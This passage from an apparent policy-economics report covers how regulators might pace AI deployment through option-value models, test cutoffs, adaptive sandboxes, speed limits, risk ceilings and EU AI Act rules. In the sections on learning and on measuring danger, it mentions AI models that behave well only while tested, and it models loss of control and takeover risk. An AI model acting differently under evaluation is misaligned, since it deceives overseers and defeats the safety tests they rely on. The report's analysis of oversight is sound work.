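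The result also assumes that a smaller trial does less damage. This is reasonable for an AI tutor but not for a system that could escape its developers' control or have its weights stolen. If the trial could cause the full loss of 100, it would be worth −11.2, which is worse than releasing the system to everyone at once, because the regulator would accept the full risk for a tenth of the first period's benefits.

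Companies face a similar choice when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying a system, running a pilot and waiting, and finds that a pilot teaches a company things about its own organization that it could not learn by waiting. It also repeats a warning from earlier research that a series of decisions counts as an option only if the downside is limited and there is a real choice to make later. An AI trial therefore has option value only if the regulator could still refuse full release afterwards, even after the developer has gained customers and investors who expect it.

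### Does expected learning always justify caution?

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that the prospect of better science should make governments more careful in the meantime only under fairly restrictive conditions.

In their model, people consume a product over two periods. The product may be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has built up from both periods. Between the periods, scientists learn something about how toxic it is. The three economists ask whether people should consume less in the first period if they expect scientists to learn more.

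The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on how much people consume now. People know they will be able to adjust their consumption to the true danger, which makes them better off on average, so they worry less about the future and consume more now. But their future also becomes more variable, because they will consume a lot after good news and little after bad news. To prepare for that, they limit their exposure to the danger by consuming less now.

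Which effect is stronger depends on the utility function *v*. Absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, and *prudence*, which measures how much people save when their future becomes riskier, is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. Expected learning justifies more caution today only if:

*P* ≥ 2*A*

With the utility function that Weitzman and Jones use, *A* is *η*/*C* and *P* is (*η* + 1)/*C*, where *C* is consumption, so the condition holds only if *η* is at most 1. In a numerical example, better science cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4 when *η* is 0.5, but raises it when *η* is 2.

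Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. If people cannot remove the toxic stock later, consumption in the example with *η* at 0.5 falls from 10 to below 2. When *η* is above 1, irreversibility and the other effects oppose each other, and the net effect can be either more caution or less.

This matters for AI because the economic models of its risks mostly use values of *η* above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central estimate was 1.5, and at that value the condition fails. Anyone who argues for caution about AI on the grounds that researchers will soon know more must therefore also show that the harm would be irreversible. The toxic product is also an imperfect comparison, because people can partly make up for early exposure by consuming less later, but they can't make up for extinction. The two-period example is a better guide to a single all-or-nothing release.

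Precautions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues note that a government cannot recover money spent on pollution controls if the pollutant turns out to be fairly harmless. A country that drove away its AI developers might not get them back either. Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to keep options open when uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis" once all the effects are counted.

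### A cutoff for imperfect evidence

Tests of AI systems rarely give a clear answer, so regulators need to decide how much evidence of danger is enough. Kaivanto answers this with signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from noisy measurements. Each system gets a score on some test of dangerousness. The scores of harmless systems follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and those of harmful systems follow an identical curve with a higher average. Because the curves overlap, a harmless system can get a high score by chance. The regulator intervenes if the score is above a cutoff, *x*<sup>∗</sup>. The cutoff with the lowest expected cost is:

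*x*<sup>∗</sup> = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) × ln{[*P*<sub>0</sub> × (*C*<sub>FP</sub> − *C*<sub>TN</sub>)] / [*P*<sub>1</sub> × (*C*<sub>FN</sub> − *C*<sub>TP</sub>)]}

The symbols mean:

- *d*′ is *discriminability*, the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A higher value means a better test.
- *P*<sub>0</sub> and *P*<sub>1</sub> are the probabilities, before the test, that the system is harmless and that it is harmful.
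- *C*<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of restricting a harmless system and *C*<sub>TN</sub> the cost of permitting it. The difference is what a false alarm costs.
- *C*<sub>FN</sub> is the cost of permitting a harmful system and *C*<sub>TP</sub> the cost of restricting it. The difference is what a missed harm costs.

Suppose the prior probability of harm is 10% and discriminability is 1. If missing a harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the greater severity exactly offsets the lower probability, and the cutoff for intervening is 0.5, halfway between the average test results with and without harm. If missing a harm is 1,000 times as bad, the cutoff falls to about −4.2. Almost every test result is above that, so the regulator would almost always intervene.

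| Cost of a missed harm, relative to a false alarm | Cutoff | Harmless systems restricted | Harmful systems permitted | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 4.3 | 0.001% | 99.95% | Proceed |
| 9 times | 0.5 | 31% | 31% | Wait and monitor |
| 100 times | −1.9 | 97% | 0.2% | Wait and monitor |
| 1,000 times | −4.2 | 99.999% | Under 0.00001% | Stop |

Kaivanto defines three zones by whether evidence could change the decision. In the "stop" zone, the regulator should restrict the system without waiting for a test, because practically no result would justify permitting it. In the "proceed" zone, practically no result would justify restricting it. Between them, evidence matters, so the regulator should wait and monitor. With Kaivanto's illustrative margin, the "stop" zone in this example begins when a missed harm is about 210 times as bad as a false alarm, and the "proceed" zone covers ratios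 below about 0.4. The middle zone is therefore very wide, and its name can mislead, because at a ratio of 100 a regulator who followed the cutoff would still restrict 97% of harmless systems.

Better tests reduce the need for blanket restrictions. If discriminability rose from 1 to 4, the cutoff at a cost ratio of 1,000 would rise from −4.2 to 0.8. The regulator would restrict only about 21% of harmless systems and miss fewer than one in 1,000 harmful ones. Developers who dislike strict rules therefore have a good reason to fund research on testing.

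If a test cannot distinguish harmful AI from safe AI, the regulator can only compare the expected losses. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain why the debate is so polarized. People who distrust the science treat every test as worthless. Whatever the tests show, those among them who fear missed harms want to stop AI, and those who fear false alarms want to let it proceed.

The formula can also include option value. If scientists expect better tests soon, permitting a harmful system now loses the chance to use them, and Kaivanto counts this lost chance as part of the loss from a missed harm. A regulator who expects better tests should therefore set a lower cutoff.

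As Kaivanto acknowledges, interest groups will dispute all the inputs. Replacing the 10% prior with 0.38%, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, would raise the cutoff at a cost ratio of 1,000 from −4.2 to about −0.8, enough to move the system out of the "stop" zone. The model is most useful for showing which disagreements matter. If a system stays in the same zone for every plausible prior, the two sides don't need to agree on one.

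### Why sandboxes may not suit foundation models

A regulator can reduce the damage a missed harm would do, as well as estimate it. A regulatory sandbox does this by limiting use. A product that would be in the "stop" zone if everyone could use it may be in the "wait and monitor" zone inside a sandbox. For example, in May 2024 Britain's medicines regulator opened the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices intended for the National Health Service. The regulator can list what might go wrong with such a device and compare the costs of different safeguards.

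Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit applications like these but not *foundation models*, general-purpose models on which developers build many applications. Nobody can list everything people might do with a foundation model. Users may misuse it by accident, criminals may misuse it deliberately or take over other people's accounts, and some models can run on private computers in any country. Without a list of uses, the regulator cannot estimate the costs that the formula requires. Kaivanto concludes that a sandbox for foundation models would need a different theory to justify it.

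This is a good reason not to treat a successful trial of one application as proof that the underlying model is safe. But it also makes it hard to use the formula to justify *permitting* a foundation model, because that calculation requires the same costs. A regulator can still limit some of the damage without a complete list of uses. For example, a developer could give 50 vetted laboratories access to a model through its own servers, keep the weights secure, and cut off access if something went wrong. That would reveal little about how criminals would use the model, but it would limit what they could do with it during the trial.

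### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slower adoption

Economists who agree about option value can still disagree about whether AI should spread faster or slower. Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

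The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where it could do the least damage. In the model's main example, the chance of a disaster ever happening starts at 20%. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because it also covers lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back afterwards, and the yearly damage in each is between one and five times its output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

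If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster improvement also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. The result holds only when the potential damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

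The pace is slow partly because people in the example learn slowly. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen only from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years it is still about 3%. Another reason is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early delay forgoes almost no benefit. If it were 50% better from the start, about 12% of sectors would adopt it immediately under the model's formula, and full adoption would take about 29 years in the slower-growth case. The model therefore supports gradual adoption more strongly than any particular timetable.

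Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A single tax on AI would slow adoption everywhere but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt freely while barring high-risk ones until a set date.

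### Gans's case for learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) was written partly in response to an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In the paper's model, a planner chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals that period's use as a share of full adoption, so the chance is 50% at half of full adoption and zero if nobody uses AI.

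The results depend on whether people can stop using AI after discovering harm. To see how, let AI bring a benefit of 1 per period at full use and cause damage of 5 per period if it is harmful, and count the second period at 90% of the first. Without any learning, the planner should adopt AI fully if the chance of harm is below 20% and otherwise not at all. With learning from use, the best levels of adoption in the first period are:

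| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Full | Full | 73% |
| 22% | None | Full | 44% |
| 25% | None | Full | None |

(These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's model. Two of the formulas printed in the January 2024 draft contain slips and give different numbers.)

When adoption is reversible, a planner should sometimes adopt AI even when they expect it to do more harm than good. At a 25% chance of harm, the expected loss in the first period is 0.25. But the planner learns whether the technology is safe, and the 75% chance of using a safe technology in the second period is worth about 0.68. Above a 32% chance of harm, the expected first-period loss exceeds the expected second-period gain.

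When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn more makes optimists adopt AI more slowly and some pessimists adopt it faster. The planner at 15% holds back a little in case bad news comes. The planner at 22% tries some AI in the hope of good news, while the planner at 25% still rejects it.

### The assumption that divides them

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however much they use the technology, while Gans assumes that they learn only by using it. Gans shows that this difference explains why the two recommendations differ. If learning does not depend on use, which he calls "lab learning", his model gives no reason to speed up adoption, and it supports delay when an optimistic planner faces an irreversible choice. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning and recommend limiting how fast a technology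 may scale up, and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that people might learn from early use and call for research on such experimentation. Fisher and Hanemann had already treated whether learning depends on use as a question of fact. A company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil off the California coast, but a biologist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down.

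AI involves both kinds of learning, and the right approach depends on the harm:

- **Harm to schools or workplaces** depends on how people respond to AI, which a laboratory cannot reproduce. Gans points out that generative AI might discourage students at first but later give them better, personalized teaching. Limited use that schools can stop is the best way to find out.
- **Help with biological weapons** is closer to lab learning. Testers can check whether a model guides people through dangerous steps without giving it to the public, and they would learn little extra from a real attack that could justify the deaths.
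- **Loss of control** is the hardest case. Waiting to see whether a released system escapes could be catastrophic, but tests before release are also unreliable. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that AI models can alter their behaviour depending on whether they are in a test or in real use. In Kaivanto's terms, a dangerous model that behaves well in tests lowers discriminability, because it scores like a safe one.

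Pre-release tests often fail to predict how AI systems will behave among millions of users, according to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*. This weakens the case for relying on laboratory evidence alone, but it supports faster adoption only where people could undo the harm.

A regulator that waits for evidence of harm may be unable to act on it when it arrives. Gans warns that by then, developers may have concentrated on one type of AI for so long that there is no safer alternative. Something similar happened with nuclear power, where military needs shaped early designs more than safety or efficiency did, and later developers found it hard to change course. Gans therefore recommends public funding for types of AI that the market neglects, so that a regulator who discovers a problem has a replacement for the dangerous system.

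## Why tighten in steps instead of choosing once?

A regulator who holds a technology back for a while, as in the two-period example, still has to decide how much the developer may do in the meantime. The developer usually knows more about the technology than the regulator, who may not even know what the developer's tests can reveal. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) conclude that an *adaptive sandbox* protects the public best under these conditions. This is a hard limit on how far the technology may go, which the regulator loosens or tightens as its own evidence changes.

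### Why a limit beats a tax

In the two economists' model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and cannot reverse what it has done. The company and the regulator both learn along the way, and the company learns at least as much. The company also accepts more risk than the regulator does, for instance because other people bear most of the harm or because it is racing against competitors.

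A simple example shows how the rules compare. Suppose a safe technology at scale *l* is worth *l* to both the company and society. A harmful one costs society *l*², but the company bears only a tenth of that. If *p* is the chance that the technology is safe, the best scale is:

- For society: *p*/[2(1 − *p*)]
- For the company: 5*p*/(1 − *p*)

When the chance of safety is 80%, society would want a scale of 2 and the company a scale of 20. Society can expect a gain of 0.8 at a scale of 2 and a loss of 64 at a scale of 20.

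A tax of 0.72 per unit of scale would also make the company stop at 2. The trouble starts if the company can run tests in private. Suppose the tests catch a harmful technology 79% of the time and never wrongly flag a safe one. A company that gets bad news gives up. One that gets a clean result becomes 95% confident that the technology is safe, pays the tax and expands to 23, although the best scale for society on the same evidence is only 9.5. The expected results for society are:

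| Rule | Company runs no tests | Company runs tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | −64 | −304 |
| Tax of 0.72 per unit | 0.8 | −3.9 |
| Fixed limit of 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Limit of 2, raised to 9.5 if the regulator sees a clean result | 0.8 | 3.8 |

With no rule or only a tax, the tests make society worse off, because a clean result encourages the company to expand too far. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this situation *weak optimism*, meaning that the company is confident enough to continue but a more cautious person with the same information would stop. They expect it wherever harms are rare and enormous, because each month without a disaster makes the company a little more confident.

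A steeper tax would help in this example, but the regulator may not know how much risk the company will accept or how it learns. The two economists prove that, without this knowledge, any rule that lacks a hard limit can have arbitrarily bad results if the losses from a harmful technology grow faster with scale than the gains from a safe one.

The adaptive sandbox gives the best possible guarantee, for the following reasons:

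1. The company might learn nothing that the regulator doesn't know. In that case, no rule can do better than letting the regulator choose the scale directly, so no rule can guarantee more than that.
2. If the company stops below the limit, its evidence has persuaded it to stop. The regulator is more cautious and would also have stopped on that evidence.
3. If the company goes up to the limit, it reaches the scale that the regulator would have chosen anyway.

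One drawback of the limit is that a company that had privately proved its product safe would still have to stop at 2 until the regulator saw the proof. This gives companies a reason to share good evidence, and in the example society gains from it, because the expected result rises from 1.4 to 3.8.

The guarantee covers the worst case only for what the company learns and how much risk it will take, so the regulator must still estimate the probability that the technology is harmful. In the example, the best limit is 9.5 if that probability is 5%, but only 0.5 if it is 50%. The proof therefore supports a kind of rule, but people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will still disagree about where to set the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that regulators can set limits too strictly or too loosely, and they don't think planning for the worst case is usually a good guide to policy. They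 defend it here because weak optimism is realistic and can have such bad results.

### Will the regulator stick to the rule?

Drug trials already work roughly like this. A company tests a new drug on larger and larger groups, and the US Food and Drug Administration can stop the trials if the results look bad. Britain's financial regulator proposed a sandbox for new financial products in 2015, and by 2020 more than 50 jurisdictions had something similar. Companies that want to serve more customers than the sandbox allows must show evidence that their product is good for consumers.

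Some of these sandboxes worked badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a legal review which found that financial regulators had become "cheerleaders" for the companies they admitted, and that harmful products such as predatory loans spread as a result. In their model, a company has less reason to stop when it gets bad news if the regulator rewards it for continuing. Inside the limit, the regulator should neither tax nor subsidize the company's expansion.

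A rule also has to be *time-consistent*, meaning that the regulator never has a good reason to abandon it later. Suppose a company stops below its limit and hints that it would continue in return for a concession. If regulators gave in, other companies would stop on purpose to win concessions. Under the adaptive sandbox, the regulator has no reason to give in, since a company that stops has presumably seen evidence that would make the regulator stop too. If a company reaches the limit and asks for more room, the regulator cannot tell how confident the company is, so it has reason to keep the limit until its own evidence improves.

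Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when a technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive sandbox is the only time-consistent rule among those that do best in the worst case. The others reward companies for going all the way to the limit, and a regulator would be tempted to withdraw the reward halfway. But the proof assumes a regulator who consistently serves the public, so it doesn't cover a new government that wants looser rules for political reasons.

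### Limits on speed

The adaptive sandbox limits how far a technology may go, regardless of how much time has passed, and everyone learns by taking it further. But some harms take time to appear at any scale. To allow for this, Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit in *Technology Speed Limits*. It sets an adjustable cap for each date, which limits how much the technology can grow from one date to the next. They show that this gives the best guarantee when people learn both from use and from waiting.

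Suppose the technology in the example will be in use for two years, with the same gains or losses each year. If nobody will learn during that time whether it is harmful, the best scale is 2 in both years. If the regulator will know after one year, the best cap for the first year is only 1, because the company cannot undo its expansion and any harm done in the first year would continue in the second. The regulator can then lift the cap if the technology is safe or keep it at 1 if it is harmful.

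Tightening a limit in these models therefore only stops further growth. Returning the technology to an earlier level may be impossible once a company has published an AI model's weights.

A speed limit can also give people time to make a technology less dangerous, for example through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a harmful technology can become safe over time and becoming safe is harder at a larger scale.

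None of this settles when a government should begin. The two economists think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up. That judgment may be right, but a good record also encourages weak optimism. The absence of a disaster between 2023 and 2026 is fairly good evidence about the safety of the systems released in those years, but much weaker evidence about the safety of more capable ones.

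### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

A government that slows AI down might want to make two promises. A *risk ceiling* caps the hazard rate in any month, and a *development deadline* caps how much later AI may reach any level of capability than it would at full speed. Gan examines whether the government can keep both promises when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. The hazard rate is:

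(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

Here *h* is the *state hazard*, the danger per month of having a model at the current level of capability. The *step hazard* is *k* × *v*, where *k* is the danger of each unit of new capability and *v* is the speed of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger.

As with state risk and transition risk, slower progress adds to the total state hazard but not to the total step hazard. Suppose a company could gain some capability in 10 months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.1. The chance of catastrophe would be about 18%. If the company took 20 months instead, the chance would rise to 26%. But if the extra time allowed safety research that halved both hazards throughout, the chance would fall to 14%.

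Gan applies the model to the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The deadline allows another 12 months, because a rival country would need roughly that long to catch up. The ceiling corresponds to a 4.8% chance of catastrophe per month for three companies combined.

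Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the last model would be about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would not be enough, and both promises could not be kept on any schedule.

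Those 17 months are a minimum, since the company also has to develop the model. In Gan's schedule, the company does only safety research for the first 12 months. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This schedule keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

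Customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years, including everything from the first 30 months. Gan assumes that the company's computing power keeps doubling every six months during those 30 months, although it would have no customers to pay for it. A real company would need enormous public funding or very patient investors to do this.

Better evidence would reduce the loss involved in keeping the promises. If the regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed, 7.5 months of pure safety research would be enough. Customers could be served during the later development, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1%, although they would still lose about half the value of the first two years. The risk would again be 8%. Measuring how well safety research works is therefore useful even before anyone knows how dangerous AI is.

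The ceiling alone doesn't guarantee a low total risk. A company whose hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's schedule has a much lower total risk because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator who cares about total risk should limit it as well as the monthly rate.

### Where the numbers come from

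The main inputs are judgments, not measurements. Gan took them from an example in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that makes AI forecasts and policy proposals. The group supposed that a regime of risk limits could lower the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and worked out how productive safety research would have to be to achieve the same reduction. The estimate of 2.9 months per halving therefore depends on a guess about the effect of a policy nobody has tried.

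Most estimates of the danger are much lower than 75%. If the risk at full speed were 10% and everything else stayed the same, the last model's hazard would be only about 4.4 times the ceiling, and the minimum amount of safety work would fall from 17 months to about six. Gan points out that the minimum would stay at 17 months if the government lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk.

The other weak point is whether safety knowledge gained on today's models will still apply to stronger ones. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its research computing to safety. If the knowledge carries over fully, pausing at once is best and cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If half of it is lost by the end and later research is up to three times as productive, the best time to start is about the ninth month, but the risk is then 27%, only slightly below the 30% for an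 immediate pause. In this scenario, the timing matters much less than whether the knowledge lasts.

### Four options for slowing down

The AI Futures Project offers a sequence of four options, beginning with the easiest to carry out:

| Option | Example | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
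| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its computing power, and whether it publishes the research |
| Older models for research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models the researchers use |
| Cap on risk | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | The danger itself |

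The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government is ready for something better. It recommends choosing either minimum shares or older models, then moving to the risk cap once competent assessors exist. The government would adjust the shares as it measured how fast AI was improving. The steps therefore depend on both what regulators can do and how dangerous AI has become.

A company could call almost any project safety research, and much real work improves safety and capability at once. Requiring companies to publish their safety research is meant to discourage them from disguising capability work, since competitors would get the results too. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be harmless if companies wasted it, and raise it once the arrangement worked.

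The middle options can backfire if safety research achieves nothing. Gan finds that minimum shares would then raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and a rule requiring older models would raise it by about 17, because both prolong the time spent with dangerous systems. The middle options also fix the delay in advance and let the risk vary, while a ceiling does the reverse. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, keeping to Gan's ceiling would delay AI by 25 months instead of 12.

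The AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap because it rewards companies for anything that lowers the danger, including safer designs that are less efficient. But the cap in its example is very loose. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. That is above both of Jones's cutoffs for an *η* of 2, even the 29% that applies if AI also halves mortality. The group calls the threshold "enormously high" and notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure once in a billion flight-hours. It accepts such a risk only as the best the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

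Members of the group are confident that strict limits should begin when AI can automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits should begin sooner, but all of them favor trying moderate limits immediately so that officials and companies learn how to run them. Gaining that experience is a good reason to start with a low step, even for someone who doubts that current models are dangerous.

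### Keeping the rules open to revision

Legal scholars have reached similar conclusions with less mathematics. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies. Regulators know little about these technologies at first, and the technologies keep changing, so rules need periodic review. For extreme risks, the paper advises regulators to specify which outcomes worry them and work through scenarios in advance.

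The paper adds that people react to rules, a danger the economic models mostly leave out. If the law imposes extra duties above a threshold of training compute, a developer may train a model just below that threshold. Strict rules can also provoke a political backlash. The paper therefore recommends preparing to cope with some harms as well as trying to prevent them.

Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, offers a more detailed plan called "algorithmic preparedness". A black swan, in Taleb's sense, is an unexpected event with extreme consequences. Kolt sets out five principles as a roadmap for regulators, not a finished legal framework:

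- **Anticipation.** Regulators should try to prevent large-scale harm before it happens, using tests, disclosures from developers and information from whistleblowers.
- **Diversification.** They should use several safeguards that are unlikely to fail together, at different stages from chip sales to public release.
- **Scalability.** Oversight must keep working as AI spreads. People cannot review millions of automated decisions, so regulators will need automated auditing tools.
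- **Experimentation.** They should test new rules and drop those that don't work.
- **More weight on the worst case.** Cost-benefit analysis should count the worst outcomes more heavily than usual.

Diversification, which means using safeguards that fail for different reasons, is the most useful addition to the case for steps. If each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they could fail together 10% of the time. Stepped rules with a single trigger have this weakness, because one bad measurement can put a developer on the wrong step for every obligation.

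Kolt also shows how a regulator could test a rule. A regulator that rewards people for finding dangerous flaws in AI systems could offer different rewards to randomly chosen groups and see which group finds the most serious flaws. It could then plant some flaws to check whether anyone notices them. These tests would work well for common faults, but they could not show whether a rule prevents a catastrophe that has never happened.

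Rules are hard to revise in practice. Kolt criticizes the draft EU AI Act's slow procedure for updating its list of high-risk uses. If AI can go from one milestone to the next in 18 months, a limit that takes a regulator two years to change is effectively fixed.

### Measuring the danger and enforcing the limits

All these arguments for adjustable limits depend on the regulator's evidence being informative. In the earlier example, clean tests persuade the regulator to raise a company's limit from 2 to 9.5. If the tests were worthless, for instance because the AI system behaved well only while under test, the chance of harm would still be 20%. Society could then expect a loss of about 10 at the raised limit, compared with a gain of 0.8 if the limit had stayed fixed at 2.

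The regulator can allow for this by taking smaller steps. If it thought there was an even chance that the clean result was worthless, its overall confidence in the technology's safety would be 87.5%, and the best limit would be 3.5. It should raise the limit further only as it gains confidence in the tests. If nobody can tell whether the tests work, an adjustable limit is no better than a fixed one.

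A cap on catastrophic risk is especially hard to apply because the risk is hard to measure. The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, but experts' estimates can differ by a factor of 100. If one assessor put a company's monthly risk at 0.02% and another at 2%, equal weighting would give 1.01%, just over the proposed cap. Giving the more worried assessor a weight of 40% would lower the average to about 0.8%, and the company could continue. Companies would also press assessors for lower figures, as the group acknowledges, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

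An underestimate of risk would also end a schedule like Gan's too early. If assessors thought the last model was a quarter as dangerous as it was, the company would stop two halvings short and miss about six months of safety work.

The other assumption is that companies obey the rules. In Gan's model they follow whatever rule the regulator sets, and in Koh and Sanguanmoo's they cannot exceed a hard limit. Real companies might try to exceed one. The AI Futures Project would place auditors inside companies with the same access as employees. It would also forbid companies to train on customers' data, since a friendly customer could otherwise do some of a company's research for it.

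Some limits are easier to check than others. Gan notes that inspectors can detect large amounts of computing power and can tell training from serving customers, but have more trouble telling safety research from capabilities research. A temporary pause is therefore easier to enforce than a rule that lets a company continue as long as it does enough safety research, even though that rule would reduce the danger more if everyone obeyed it.

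## How do current laws and proposals put the steps into practice?

No government has yet adopted a risk ceiling or a speed limit for AI. The laws in force use cruder triggers, such as what people use a system for, how much computing power went into training it and how much money its developer earns. The European Union has gone furthest. In the United States, three states have passed laws that mainly require disclosure, federal officials have restricted models case by case, and Congress has not passed any of the stronger bills before it.

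### Europe's tiers of use

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sorts most AI systems by use into four tiers, which Fry (2025) describes in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*. The Act prohibits a few uses, including social scoring and software that infers emotions at work or school (with exceptions for medicine and safety). High-risk uses include hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment if the system changes substantially. Limited-risk systems carry lighter transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems carry none.

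The same language model can therefore fall into several tiers. A system that uses it is high-risk if an employer ranks job applicants with it, but not if a shop suggests recipes with it.

The prohibitions took effect in February 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the supporting technical standards were not ready. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

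Fry objects that some of AI's harms are uncertainties, not risks, so sorting them by risk makes a judgment look like a measurement. This criticism is fair when the tiers are used as a guide to unfamiliar dangers. It matters less for hiring software, because an auditor can count its errors.

*The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement of 16 November 2026 from the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, recommends basing the pace of deployment on more than a system's use. Lower-risk applications would move faster, while systems that are highly autonomous or hard to withdraw would need stronger testing and human oversight. This is close to the economists' advice about option value.

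### A threshold of computing power

Tiers of use don't suit general-purpose models because nobody can list all the models' uses in advance, so the Act has separate rules for them, triggered mainly by training compute. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the law presumes that the model carries *systemic risk*, meaning it could do large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, but has to supply the evidence.

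Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The rules have applied since August 2025. The Commission can enforce them for new models from 2026 and for older ones from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

A fixed threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three, which is below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The European Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months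 after the designation if it has new reasons.

### How the Code of Practice invokes the precautionary principle

The Act leaves open how a developer should assess systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in the details in a chapter on safety and security. The European Commission notes that this chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects that it may influence norms worldwide as a minimum standard. Most leading Western developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

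In one of the Code's opening recitals, signatories recognize the "important role" of the precautionary principle, particularly where the scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. The only stated consequence is that companies should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify systemic risks. On its own, the recital is the mildest version of the principle's weak form, because it neither requires a company to stop when uncertain nor assigns the burden of proof.

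The binding parts of the Code are more precautionary than the recital. A company that signs must:

1. Define measurable tiers of capability for each main risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached.
2. Describe the safeguards that each tier would require, and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.
3. Run light tests at set points during development, defined for instance by time or training compute, and a full assessment before release.
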